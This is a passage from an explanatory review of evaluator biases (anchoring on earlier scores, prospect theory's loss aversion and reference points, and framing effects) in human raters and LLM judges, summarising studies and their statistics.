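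The overall score is much less informative. The researchers had planned to detect a difference of 0.25 points, but scores varied more than they had expected. Given that variation, a standard calculation shows that a trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 points. The faulty chart lowered the overall score by only 0.52 points, so the trial could easily have missed anchoring even if no reviewer had changed an overall score. In fact, 39 of the 54 reviewers left it unchanged. The 13 least confident reviewers ended up half a point below their counterparts in the control group, but 13 people are too few to support a conclusion.

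The trial also tested a mild form of anchoring, in which the anchor was the reviewer's own earlier score and reviewers had an obvious reason to abandon it. Someone else's score may have more influence. In another experiment that Liu and colleagues cite, 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing those of fictitious colleagues.

### Earlier scores in an LLM judge's prompt

An LLM judge often sees someone else's score. In many automated systems, one model writes a draft, a judge scores it, and the first model revises it until it passes. When the judge scores the next version, its prompt can still include the record of earlier attempts. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) measured how this record affects the score.

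They prepared 20 texts of decent quality, five each of summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. Judges scored them from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, under three prompt conditions. The first contained only the task, the text and the scoring criteria. The second added a note that the text was a revision. The third included the revision note, an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a "prior score", which the researchers drew at random from 0 to just under 4. The text was the same in all three conditions. Eight models judged every text 100 times in each condition at each of four temperatures, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Of the 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a usable score.

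Seven of the eight models scored the same texts lower with the full record than with none:

| Judge | Change in score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

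The last model is the exception, and the increases in pass rate for the last two are within the margin of error. The size of the effect is uncertain even for Claude (95% interval −1.14 to −0.25), because 20 texts are a small sample no matter how often the judges score them. Scores for code reviews hardly changed on average (−0.05), while scores for the other three kinds of text fell by about 0.3 points. All eight judges date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may be less affected, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol showed no detectable pull from recorded decisions in the experiment by Yao and colleagues.

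The experiment does not show that the number caused the drop, because the third prompt also differs from the second in its attempt number and layout. A judge might mark a text down merely because it is on its third attempt. To separate these effects, the researchers would need a fourth prompt with the same layout and an irrelevant number. The revision note alone had some effect. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average of 5.00 with no record, 4.80 with the note and 4.36 with the full record. The experiment also had no high anchors, so it can't show whether an earlier 4.8 would raise a score.

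### A threshold or a pull

For the same piece of writing, Kapetanovic and colleagues measured the probability GPT-4.1 gave to each possible first digit of the score. Without a record of an earlier score, it gave "5" a probability of 93% and "4" a probability of 7%. With the record, the probability of "4" rose to almost 100%, and an earlier score of 1.0 had practically the same effect as one of 3.9. The researchers call this a threshold-like response. Llama 3.2 3B showed a weaker version of the pattern, and two larger Llama models showed no real shift.

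This is more like human anchoring than it looks. If people adjust from an anchor only to the nearest answer they find plausible, any two anchors below the plausible range lead to the same answer. A judge that considers anything from 4 to 5 reasonable for this text would give it a 4 after every anchor in the experiment.

The pattern didn't hold for all of GPT-4.1's judgements either. On a summary from a separate test, its score rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score. The fitted line runs from about 3.4 after an earlier score of 1.0 to 4.2 after an earlier score of 3.9. The summary received nearly the same score, 4.2, with no record.

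That separate test compared two common remedies. With the ordinary prompt, the record lowered the summary's score by 0.43. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason through each criterion before scoring increased the drop to 0.63. With a warning to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notes, the drop was 0.46. The warning did stop the score from rising and falling with the earlier number, so a developer who tested only whether earlier scores of 1.0 and 3.9 led to different new scores would wrongly conclude that the warning had worked.

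### Wrong labels on real messages

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 marketing messages from a company's compliance checks. People had already sorted the messages into compliant, drifting and prohibited, and these labels served as the correct answers. An older classifier had labelled about half of the messages correctly. GPT-4.1 then judged them again, in some cases with an earlier label in its prompt, so the anchor was a category rather than a number.

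On the 222 messages the classifier had mislabelled, GPT-4.1 found the right label 21.6% of the time with no record and 23.0% with only the revision note. When it also saw the classifier's wrong label, its accuracy fell to 11.3%. For the 219 messages the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers made up a wrong earlier label. Accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and GPT-4.1 switched to the made-up label on 17 of the 167 messages it had judged correctly without a record.

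The warning worked better here than on the summary. Among those 219 messages, accuracy was 74.4% both with and without the wrong label. Even with the warning, though, the wrong label cut the correction rate for the classifier's own errors from 29.7% to 22.5%. Step-by-step reasoning raised that rate to 36.9% when no record was shown, but it was still 22.5% with the wrong label. The most reliable remedy is to leave the record out of the prompt.

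The earlier label was wrong in every case, so the test measures the harm from bad anchors, not the overall effect of showing the classifier's real output. That output was right about half the time and might have helped GPT-4.1 on those messages.

### When an anchor is information

Some developers put a scored example in the judge's prompt on purpose, to show what a score means. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested this on 1,753 questions, each with one correct answer and three worse ones. GPT-5.4 rated every answer from 1 to 10 and passed a question only if the correct answer got the single highest score. It passed 71.7% of the questions with no example in the prompt and 72.4% to 73.8% with one or two, depending on the type of example. A poor answer worked best as the example. An example from a different category of question did as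 well as a good answer from the same category, which suggests that the examples helped the judge use the scale consistently but taught it little about the task.

These gains are small compared with a margin of error of about 2 points, and they disappeared when Lail and Markham averaged eight ratings per answer. Accuracy was then 81.5% without an example and 81.0% to 81.7% with one. Averaging already removes most of the noise that an example might reduce. A one-sentence criterion for the type of question raised accuracy more, to 74.7% with one rating and 83.6% with eight.

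The test can't show whether the examples moved the overall level of the scores. All four answers to a question were rated with the same example, so a shift that affected them equally wouldn't change which one won. The example's score also came from a single call to GPT-5.4 itself, so it could make the judge more consistent but couldn't bring it closer to a human standard. That would require an example with a score that people had agreed on.

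A random number is always contamination, because it has no connection with the answer's quality. An earlier score for a previous draft is often contamination too, since the faults it reflects may have been fixed. An accurate score for the same answer is harder to classify, because whether it counts as contamination depends on what the new rating is for.

Suppose two evaluators make independent errors of the same size, and the second sees the first one's score and gives it a weight of 0.36, the same pull as the wheel had. The second rating is then partly an average of two opinions, so its error variance is 46% lower. This helps if the developer wants the best single rating. But the errors of the two ratings now have a correlation of 0.49 instead of 0, so the second rating is no longer an independent check, and the two evaluators will seem to confirm each other more than they do. To get both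 an independent check and the benefit of the earlier score, the developer can record the second evaluator's rating before revealing that score.

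## Prospect theory: gains, losses and the reference point

A reference point can pull a judgement towards it, as an anchor does, but it can also divide outcomes into gains and losses, which people then treat differently. Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed prospect theory, the best-known account of this, as an alternative to expected utility theory. In expected utility theory, a person values each possible final state, such as their total wealth, and weights each value by its probability. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) considered it psychologically unrealistic to assume that people think in terms of final states. Someone who wins $50 thinks of it as a gain of $50, not as a slightly larger fortune.

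### From outcomes to values

Prospect theory divides a choice into two phases. In the first, framing, people form a picture of the options, including the reference point that counts as zero. In the second, valuation, they value each option and pick the one with the highest value. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, acknowledged that no formal theory of framing existed, so prospect theory specifies how people choose once they have a reference point but describes only vaguely where that point comes from.

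Valuation starts by coding each outcome as a gain or loss x, measured from the reference point. A value function then converts x into a subjective value. With the 1992 estimates it is:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 · (−x)^0.88 for losses

The exponent of 0.88 produces diminishing sensitivity, so a change matters less the further it is from the reference point. Going from a gain of $10 to one of $20 adds 6.4 units of value, but going from $110 to $120 adds only 5.0. The multiplier of 2.25, λ, measures loss aversion, so winning $100 is worth 57.5 units and losing $100 is worth −129.5.

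These estimates come from only 25 graduate students, who spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the exponent and λ to each student separately and reported the medians.

Some of the students' answers show loss aversion without any curve fitting. Before accepting a coin toss that could lose them $100, the median student wanted a possible win of $202. In another problem, one coin toss paid −$20 or +$50, and the other paid −$50 or +x. The median student set x at $112, wanting $62 more in winnings to make up for a $30 larger loss. The researchers then added $70 to each fixed outcome, an amount that is trivial compared with a person's lifetime wealth but that turned every loss into a gain. One toss now paid $50 or $120 and the other $20 or x, and the median student wanted only $29 more in winnings to make up for the same $30 difference.

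In the last step, people multiply each value by a decision weight instead of the actual probability. They give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and large ones. The median student valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14 and a 95% chance at $78. Decision weights matter less when evaluators rate answers, because they seldom see stated probabilities.

### The disease problem

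The most famous demonstration asks people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave two groups of students the same programmes in different words:

| Description | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 saved: chosen by 72% | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is: chosen by 28% |
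| Lives lost (155 people) | 400 die: chosen by 22% | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 do: chosen by 78% |

Saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, so the rows describe the same choice. The wording changes the reference point. "Saved" suggests a starting point where everyone dies, and "die" suggests one where everyone lives.

The value function predicts the reversal if we apply the estimates for money to lives and leave out probability weighting. Saving 200 people for certain is worth 106 units, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 93, so the sure option wins. In the other version, 400 certain deaths are worth −439 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is worth −418, so the gamble wins.

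The reversal comes from diminishing sensitivity combined with a shift in the reference point, not from loss aversion. Within each version, both options are on the same side of the reference point, so λ multiplies both or neither, and the reversal would still occur with λ = 1.

Researchers dispute whether the two descriptions mean the same thing to readers. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the sure option better than the gamble. In experiments from 2014 and 2015, the effect largely disappeared once Mandel allowed for how people interpreted the numbers. Similarly, an evaluator may not treat the question of which answer is worse as the opposite of which is better.

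### A choice between accuracy and warmth

Tversky and Kahneman (1991) extended the theory to choices without risk, such as which product to buy. An option can be a gain on one attribute and a loss on another, relative to the reference point, and the theory assumes that losses weigh more than gains.

Take two answers to a worried patient's question, scored out of 10 for accuracy and warmth. Answer A scores 8 for accuracy and 4 for warmth, and answer B scores 5 and 7. If the evaluator's reference point is A, switching to B gains 3 points of warmth and loses 3 points of accuracy:

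3^0.88 − 2.25 · 3^0.88 = 2.63 − 5.92 = −3.29

The evaluator therefore keeps A when A is the reference point. If the reference point is B, switching to A gains 3 points of accuracy and loses 3 points of warmth. That switch is also worth −3.29, so the evaluator keeps B.

An evaluator who starts from A strongly prefers it. Warmth would have to rise by 7.5 points to make up for losing 3 points of accuracy, which would put B's warmth score at 11.5, above the maximum of 10. But if the reference point is a mediocre answer that scores 5 for accuracy and 4 for warmth, A and B are each a gain of 3 points on one attribute, and the evaluator is indifferent between them.

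The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a fixed score, so it cannot represent the preferences of evaluators who prefer whichever answer they start from. Suppose half the evaluators start from A and half from B. Their votes split evenly, and the model gives the answers equal scores, as if the evaluators had no preference. If most of them happened to start from A, the model would give A the higher score.

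The example takes its numbers from gambles over money and assumes that a point of accuracy matters as much as a point of warmth. But there is evidence for the general pattern in ordinary purchases. *Reference dependence loss aversion and brand choice* fitted a model with reference points and loss aversion to shops' scanner data. The model explained customers' choices and predicted their later ones better than a standard model did.

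### What sets the reference point

The simplest candidate for the reference point is the status quo, what a person has now. For an evaluator, this might be the draft already in use or the reply a customer service system currently gives.

In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2006), Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin instead define the reference point as what a person recently had reason to expect. If several outcomes seemed possible, the person compares the actual one with each of them, weighted by how likely it seemed. Someone who expected either $0 or $100 and receives $50 has a gain relative to $0 and a loss relative to $100. An evaluator who expected an accuracy score of 8 from a well-known model will treat a 5 as a loss, even if the answer currently in use scores only 4.

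The two accounts make different predictions when a change is announced in advance. If an evaluator has known for weeks that B will replace A, A is still the status quo but the evaluator expects B. Loss aversion should then favour A if the reference point is the status quo, and B if it is the expected outcome.

In 2015, Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart tested a third possibility, that the range of values on offer determines how large a gain or loss seems. People who saw possible gains of up to $40 and losses of up to $20 were loss averse. When the ranges were equal, loss aversion disappeared, and when losses had the wider range, it reversed. Decision by sampling, in which people value an amount by its rank among comparable ones, predicts this pattern. In the first condition, if the amounts are evenly spread, a $10 loss is larger than half of the losses on offer, while a $10 gain is larger than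 only a quarter of the gains. On this account, zero still separates gains from losses, but the loss-aversion parameter λ depends on the experimenter's list of gambles rather than being a stable trait of the person.

### How strong is loss aversion?

Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, collected 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles. The mean was 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.10, and few study characteristics changed it much. Two other reviews, listed in Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024), found lower values. One covered 33 studies of brand choice and estimated λ at 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the statistical model. The other covered 17 studies of lotteries and estimated it at 1.31.

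The lowest estimate of λ comes from Brown's collection, as does the highest. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) describes a reanalysis of that collection by Yechiam and Zeif. When the gains and losses on offer were of equal size and the lotteries were not in order, λ was 1.07, not reliably different from 1. This agrees with Walasek and Stewart's result, although Yechiam is one of the main critics of loss aversion.

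These differences matter in the example of accuracy and warmth. Keeping the exponent at 0.88, switching away from whichever answer is the reference point is worth:

| Source of the estimate | λ | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman, 25 students | 2.25 | −3.29 |
| Brown and colleagues, 607 estimates | 1.955 | −2.51 |
| Brand choice, 33 studies | 1.49 to 1.73 | −1.29 to −1.92 |
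| Lotteries, 17 studies | 1.31 | −0.82 |
| Yechiam and Zeif, equal gains and losses | 1.07 | −0.18 |

At the top of the table, the evaluator would nearly always keep the reference answer, but at the bottom a small difference in quality would change the verdict.

In *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (2018), David Gal and Derek Rucker argued that losses do not generally weigh more than gains, and that many supposed examples only show inertia, because keeping what one has requires no action. If they are right, such examples may not carry over to a labelling screen, where an evaluator has to click on A or B and inertia favours neither answer. Collins, in *Kahneman and Tversky’s “debatable” loss aversion assumption*, shares some of the scepticism of loss aversion's critics about behavioural science but doubts their stronger claims.

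The rest of the theory has held up better. In 2020, Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the 1979 experiments with 4,098 people in 19 countries. The results replicated for 94% of the items, though some effects were smaller than in the original. But most of the items offer only gains or only losses, so λ cancels out, as it does in the disease problem. The replication therefore supports diminishing sensitivity and probability weighting much more directly than a λ of 2. It is well established that people treat gains and losses differently, but the size of λ seems to depend heavily on the set of options.

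### Language models rating gains and losses

Researchers have given similar gambles to language models. For evaluators, the most informative experiment is by Marks and Vollberg (2026), who also asked for ratings and varied what else the model could see. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, they asked models to rate how they would feel about winning or losing between £0.20 and £12, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). They interpret the ratings as a measure of how a model maps outcomes to words about feelings, not as evidence that it has feelings.

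Nine chat models rated each outcome in a separate prompt. Two of them, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated the outcomes under two other conditions. In the memory condition, the prompt included the model's own earlier answers. In the joint condition, the model rated all 40 outcomes in one list. Each condition had 30 simulated participants, which were independent runs with different selections or orders of questions. A second study used percentage changes in a share price instead of amounts in pounds.

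The ratings became much closer to proportional as the models saw more of the other outcomes. The table gives the fitted exponents for the two models, where 1 would mean that ratings rise in proportion to the amount. The third column converts the exponents from the first study into the ratio they imply between the ratings of a £12 win and a £0.20 win, which is 60 times smaller:

| What the model saw | Exponent, pounds | Implied ratio of ratings | Exponent, share prices |
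|---|---|---|---|
| One outcome alone | 0.16–0.20 | about 2 | 0.26–0.43 |
| Its earlier answers too | 0.34–0.56 | 4 to 10 | 0.52–0.68 |
| All outcomes together | 0.87–0.98 | 35 to 55 | 0.98–0.99 |

The rating of an outcome judged alone therefore shows whether the outcome is good or bad but gives little information about how good or bad it is. Across all nine models, the exponents for outcomes rated alone ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. At 0.03, the upper limit for GPT-4o mini, a £12 win is rated only 13% higher than a £0.20 win. These curves resemble the human value function in shape but are far steeper near zero and flatter beyond it. The human exponent of 0.88, which comes from choices rather than ratings, is closer to the models' joint results.

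Marks and Vollberg suggest that a model relies on general associations between money and feelings when it has nothing to compare, and spaces its ratings according to the amounts when it can see several. Writing the ratings as a list might also contribute, because a model may tend to spread out the numbers in a list. But the curves also straightened in the memory condition, where the model still gave one rating at a time. The results varied a great deal between runs, however, from nearly straight lines to near-steps.

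### Gains rated above losses

When the models rated outcomes alone, eight of the nine gave gains more extreme ratings than equal losses, the opposite of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash gave wins of £6 to £12 an average rating of almost exactly +50, the top of the scale, but losses of the same size only about −25. For amounts up to £2, its ratings were four times as strong for wins as for losses. The exception, Llama 3.1 70B, rated losses more strongly below about £2 and gains more strongly above that. People who did the same task in earlier research rated gains and losses about equally strongly.

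Training models to be agreeable can't fully explain the cheerful ratings, though it might explain some of the effect. An earlier version of the experiment included the base model of Llama 3.1 405B, which had only learned to predict text. Its average rating was about +41 for a £5 win and −32 for a £5 loss. Marks and Vollberg point out that positive emotion words are more common than negative ones in written language, and the model could have absorbed this pattern. They treat the base-model result as preliminary because the prompts were slightly different and the provider withdrew the model before they could repeat the test.

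The effect of comparison on this asymmetry varied. When GPT-5 nano rated all the amounts together, the difference between gains and losses disappeared, while Kimi K2.5 came to rate losses slightly more strongly. When earlier answers were visible, GPT-5 nano still rated gains more strongly at £1, but rated losses more strongly above about £10. In the share-price study, both conditions removed the asymmetry in both models.

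The same nine models also chose between gambles and sure amounts. Estimates of λ from those choices ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, so loss aversion was weak and inconsistent. Five models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when its expected value (the average payout, weighted by probability) was higher than the sure amount, and at most 10% of the time when it was lower. When the two values were equal, most models usually took the sure amount.

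Comparison may explain why the models' ratings and choices differ, without the models having a separate set of values for each. A choice always includes something to compare, and comparison tended to weaken the asymmetry in ratings as well. The models' ratings also did not predict their choices reliably better than the amounts of money did. McGraw and colleagues have argued that comparison has the opposite effect in people, because loss aversion appears when a choice makes them weigh a gain against a loss.

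The experiment tested only two models in all three conditions, and neither was among the strongest of 2026. Many choices were also nearly deterministic, which leaves little information for estimating λ.

### Why estimates for language models disagree

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, gave seven models a standard series of lotteries and obtained values of λ from 0.01 to 4.0. The extreme values probably reflect the fitting procedure more than the models. Prospect theory fitted the choices of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B so poorly that the researchers rejected it for those two models. It generally fitted the larger models better, but their λ was still unstable. Replacing numerical probabilities with phrases such as "highly likely" also changed the estimates.

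Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, identify a more general problem with λ. Most methods estimate it together with decisiveness, which is how reliably someone picks the option they value more. In a choice between two losses, doubling λ doubles the difference in value between the options. This affects choices exactly as doubling decisiveness would, so the data can't separate the two. When Ge and colleagues fitted the standard version of prospect theory, they got a λ of 1,000 for several models, the highest value the procedure allowed.

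Their own comparison does not use λ. They gave 20 models and 360 people the same choices, varying the order of the options, whether the outcomes were gains or losses, and how much explanation they asked the models for. The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, behaved much like a calculator of expected value, with correlations of 0.86 to 1, and order and gain or loss framing hardly affected them. For conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek Chat, the correlations were below 0.5, and both order and framing had large effects. Framing affected people less than it affected the conversational models.

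Training in mathematics seems to account for much of the difference. The ordinary version of Qwen2.5 7B was in the conversational group, while the mathematical version was in the reasoning group. These findings come from only three basic pairs of gambles, which the researchers chose partly because people tend to depart from expected value on them.

Studies may disagree partly because they test models from different groups and partly because they give different instructions. Wang and colleagues told GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash not to calculate expected values, which ruled out the strategy that reasoning models normally use. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) let a small reasoning model, Qwen3 4B, think freely, and it showed little loss aversion. It also reversed the endowment effect. People tend to ask more for an object they own than they would pay to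 get it, but Qwen3 named lower prices as a seller than as a buyer, perhaps because training had made it too helpful to bargain.

### Scenarios in words

The wording of a scenario can affect a model's choices more than whether it mentions gains or losses. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, gave five models a safe option, a moderate risk and a high risk, all with equal expected value, in several invented situations. When the models coached a team that was tied in a championship game, they chose the safe option in 89% of runs. When the team was behind, they chose the riskiest option in 86%. The pattern reversed for career decisions, where the models took the safe option 87% of the time when facing losses and only 42% when facing gains. In a business merger, their choices were almost the same for gains and losses.

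When Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 the options in purely mathematical form, the effects disappeared. Payne concludes that the models had absorbed the bias from language. The championship result is weaker evidence for this than its size suggests, because the two versions describe different facts. The losing team is 15 points behind with two minutes left, so keeping the opponent from adding half a point to its lead is useless, and any coach might gamble. The two descriptions in the disease problem at least imply the same number of deaths.

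Models can also copy loss aversion from a description of it. Yechiam and Tarabeih told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B about an invented experiment and then offered them the same coin tosses. Qwen's average λ was 1.74 after it read that most participants had been loss averse, and about 0.93 after it read that most had favoured gains. For GPT-4o, the figures were about 1.24 and 1.07. Changing the experiment's supposed size from 10,583 participants to 43 made practically no difference.

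Abstracts of real studies had a similar effect. GPT-4o's λ was 1.09 without any reading, 1.79 after the abstract by Brown and colleagues, and 1.04 after the one by Yechiam and Zeif. This is less surprising given that the prompt told the model to answer using only the information provided. The invented experiment is better evidence of copying because its description did not include that instruction. It also suggests a risk that LLM judges given examples of human verdicts in their prompts will copy people's reference point along with their standards.

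### From gambles to answers

With gambles, unlike texts, the experimenter knows the true size of every outcome, so Marks and Vollberg could show that ratings given alone were badly compressed. If an LLM judge gives two good answers 8 and 9 when it rates them separately, the scores alone don't show whether the true difference is small or the judge has compressed a large one. Marks and Vollberg's result makes compression more plausible, but ratings of imagined winnings may not behave like ratings of text.

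The estimates of λ are harder to apply to judging answers, because an answer has no obvious zero point as a gamble does. It is a gain or loss only relative to a standard the evaluator supplies. The models were also choosing or rating outcomes for themselves, while a judge assesses an answer for someone else. Among the human studies, those of brand choice are a closer match, because shoppers trade off attributes such as price and quality much as evaluators trade off accuracy and warmth.

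A judge with a λ close to 1 may still have a reference point. Diminishing sensitivity alone is enough to reverse choices in the disease problem, and earlier cases can shift an LLM judge's decisions through contrast even if it weighs gains and losses equally. A judge that is consistent on gambles may also be inconsistent elsewhere. Reasoning models can calculate a gamble's expected value and ignore the framing, but there is no such formula for the quality of an explanation. Their judgements of text may therefore resemble their answers to Payne's worded scenarios more than their answers to the mathematical ones.

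Training methods named after prospect theory build a version of its value function into the training objective, but they do not test whether evaluators follow it. A direct test would present answer A to a judge as the one currently in use and ask whether B should replace it, then swap their roles while keeping their positions on the page fixed. Loss aversion over attributes predicts that the judge would prefer whichever answer is in use. Inertia predicts the same, so the test would also need a version in which the judge chooses between A and B as replacements for a third answer. If that answer is as accurate as A but colder, and otherwise close to it, loss aversion predicts that the judge would still prefer A, while inertia predicts no preference between A and B.

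## How the wording of the question changes the verdict

In the disease problem, describing the same deaths as lives saved or lives lost reversed most people's choices. This is one example of a framing effect, a change of verdict when the same facts or the same question are put in different words. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, argued that results in this field looked contradictory because researchers had used one name for three different things:

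- Risky-choice framing describes the outcomes of gambles as gains or as losses, and changes how willing people are to take a risk. The disease problem belongs here.
- Attribute framing describes one property of an item in positive or negative terms, and changes how good the item seems.
- Goal framing stresses either the benefits of doing something or the costs of not doing it, and changes how persuasive an appeal is. According to *Framing Effects*, an overview by Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie, people are usually more likely to act when the appeal stresses the costs.

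Attribute framing matters most for evaluators because they seldom choose between gambles or need persuading to act. For example, a judge's prompt might describe an answer as meeting 8 of 10 criteria or as failing 2 of 10. The question can also vary, for example from "Which answer is better?" to "Which answer is worse?"

### Lean beef and fat beef

The standard example of attribute framing comes from Levin and Gaeth's *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information* (1988). Consumers rated ground beef more favourably when it was labelled "75% lean" than when it was labelled "25% fat", but the difference shrank when they tasted the meat. Levin and Gaeth suggest that people average the label with their other evidence, so tasting the meat reduces the label's effect. By the same reasoning, wording should matter less to an evaluator who reads the whole answer than to one who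 relies on a summary of it.

### Choosing and rejecting

If "which is better?" and "which is worse?" are exact opposites, the share of people who pick an answer as better and the share who pick it as worse must add up to 100%. In 1993 the psychologist Eldar Shafir reported that they often don't. In one problem, participants read about two divorcing parents. One was unremarkable. The other had an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but also minor health problems and a lot of work travel. When Shafir asked which parent should get custody, 64% picked the second parent. When he asked a different group which parent to deny custody, 55% picked the same parent, for a total of 119%.

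Shafir attributed this to compatibility, meaning that people look for strengths when they choose and for weaknesses when they reject. An option with more of both is therefore chosen and rejected disproportionately often. For example, evaluators might pick a lively explanation of how vaccines work that contains one factual error more often than a plain, correct one, both when asked "which is better?" and when asked "which is worse?".

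Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, gave all eight of Shafir's problems to 1,026 people online. Two problems produced a similar effect, two produced the opposite and four produced none, and the average effect was practically zero. Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, replied that the descriptions had changed their meaning. In new surveys, people rated several traits of the unremarkable parent, such as "average working hours", as clearly positive. Shafir and Cheek replaced the traits, and the effect came back:

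| Custody problem | Award to the mixed parent | Deny to the mixed parent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1993 | 64% | 55% | 119% |
| Same text, 2021 | 54% | 48% | 102% |
| Updated traits, 2024 | 71% | 57% | 128% |

A second updated version, closer to the original text, gave 119%. So the effect is real, but Shafir and Cheek selected the traits to produce it, and nobody selects the strengths and weaknesses of ordinary AI answers that way.

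A rival theory, accentuation, holds that people feel more need to justify a choice than a rejection, so differences between the options weigh more when they choose. The percentage of people choosing an attractive option and the percentage rejecting it should then total more than 100%, and the total for an unattractive option should be less. Chandrashekar and colleagues found support for this, and *Accentuation explains the difference between choice and rejection better than compatibility* (Ganzach, 2025) also favours it. In their replication, Chandrashekar and colleagues found totals of 119% for an attractive lottery and 80% for an unpopular political candidate. In Shafir's original data, however, the total for the same candidate was 113%, which accentuation does not predict.

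Mistaken clicks could also explain much of the replication. When asked to choose a lottery, 85% of people chose the attractive one, so about 15% of the group asked to reject a lottery should have rejected it, but 33% did. This is what would happen if a quarter of that group had clicked on the option they preferred by mistake. The same assumption predicts that 70% would reject the unpopular candidate, and 71% did. Mistaken clicks cannot explain the updated custody problem, because most people preferred the mixed parent there, and even completely random clicking would raise denials only to 50%. The risk of reversed clicks is a reason for developers to avoid asking "which is worse?", whichever theory is right.

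### When the wording carries information

Psychologists traditionally treated framing effects as errors, because the two descriptions of the same thing are logically equivalent. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argued that these effects are errors only if the descriptions are also information equivalent, meaning that a listener can learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. But the choice is often informative. In an earlier experiment by McKenzie and Nelson, people were more likely to call a half-filled cup "half empty" if it had started out full, and listeners who heard "half empty" tended to infer that it had. Listeners could therefore learn the speaker's reference point from the wording. Similarly, calling beef "25% fat" suggests that it is fattier than usual.

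In *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) tested whether such inferences alone can produce a framing effect. Students rated a high-school basketball player's value to a college team on a scale from 0 to 10. They gave an average rating of 4.93 when told he had "made 40%" of his shots and 3.42 when told he had "missed 60%". A second group read the same descriptions but estimated the percentage of shots a typical player makes. They guessed 42% after reading "made" and 49% after reading "missed".

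Leong and colleagues then passed each estimate to a new participant, along with a neutral description that gave both percentages. The new participants averaged 5.50 when their estimate came from someone who had read "made" and 4.46 when it came from someone who had read "missed". They showed a framing effect without having seen a one-sided description. This effect was about two-thirds the size of the ordinary one, but the difference could be due to chance.

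People who already know what is typical have less to infer from the wording of a question, so it should affect them less. In a second experiment, the estimated effect of wording on ratings of a potential recruit for a professional team fell from 2.27 points among people who got every question wrong on a six-question basketball quiz to 0.56 among those who got them all right. Basketball knowledge did not change the effect of wording on ratings of a medical treatment. In an unplanned analysis, the effect on ratings of the recruit shrank with knowledge only among women. Men showed no framing effect at any level of knowledge.

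Comparisons can also imply a reference point. "Girls are just as good as boys at math" makes boys the standard, even though it states that the two groups are equal. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, gave people a short report containing such sentences and asked which group was naturally more skilled. Among participants who did not name these sentences as an influence, 77% picked boys when boys were the standard and 35% when girls were. People who were better at working out what a speaker implies were also more likely to pick the standard group. Asking "is answer A as good as answer B?" might therefore bias an evaluator towards B.

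The same experiment shows a limit of Sher and McKenzie's defence. Readers may correctly infer that a writer thinks of boys as the standard, but this doesn't make the writer right, and the report they read described equal results.

### What this defence covers in an evaluation prompt

An evaluator can sensibly respond to the wording when the person who chose it knew something about the answer that the evaluator doesn't. If a colleague who has read hundreds of answers writes that this one "failed 2 of 10 checks", the word "failed" may indicate that most answers do better. An evaluator who doesn't know the usual result can reasonably lower the rating.

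The defence doesn't cover a fixed template. If a developer puts "Is this answer not truthful?" above every answer, the wording can't help separate good answers from bad ones, because the developer chose it before seeing any of the answers. But a single prompt doesn't show that the wording is fixed, so an LLM judge may reasonably treat the question as a sign that the developer doubts the answer. If it does, the wording distorts the label it gives that answer.

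Developers can also word a question to set the standard they want. "Is anything wrong with it?" sounds stricter than "Is it acceptable?", and the right reply to both is yes when an answer has a small flaw. So only questions that are true opposites can test whether a judge is consistent. If the result with the basketball experts carries over to language models, a judge should infer less from the wording when the prompt states what a typical answer looks like.

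### Is it toxic, or is it non-toxic?

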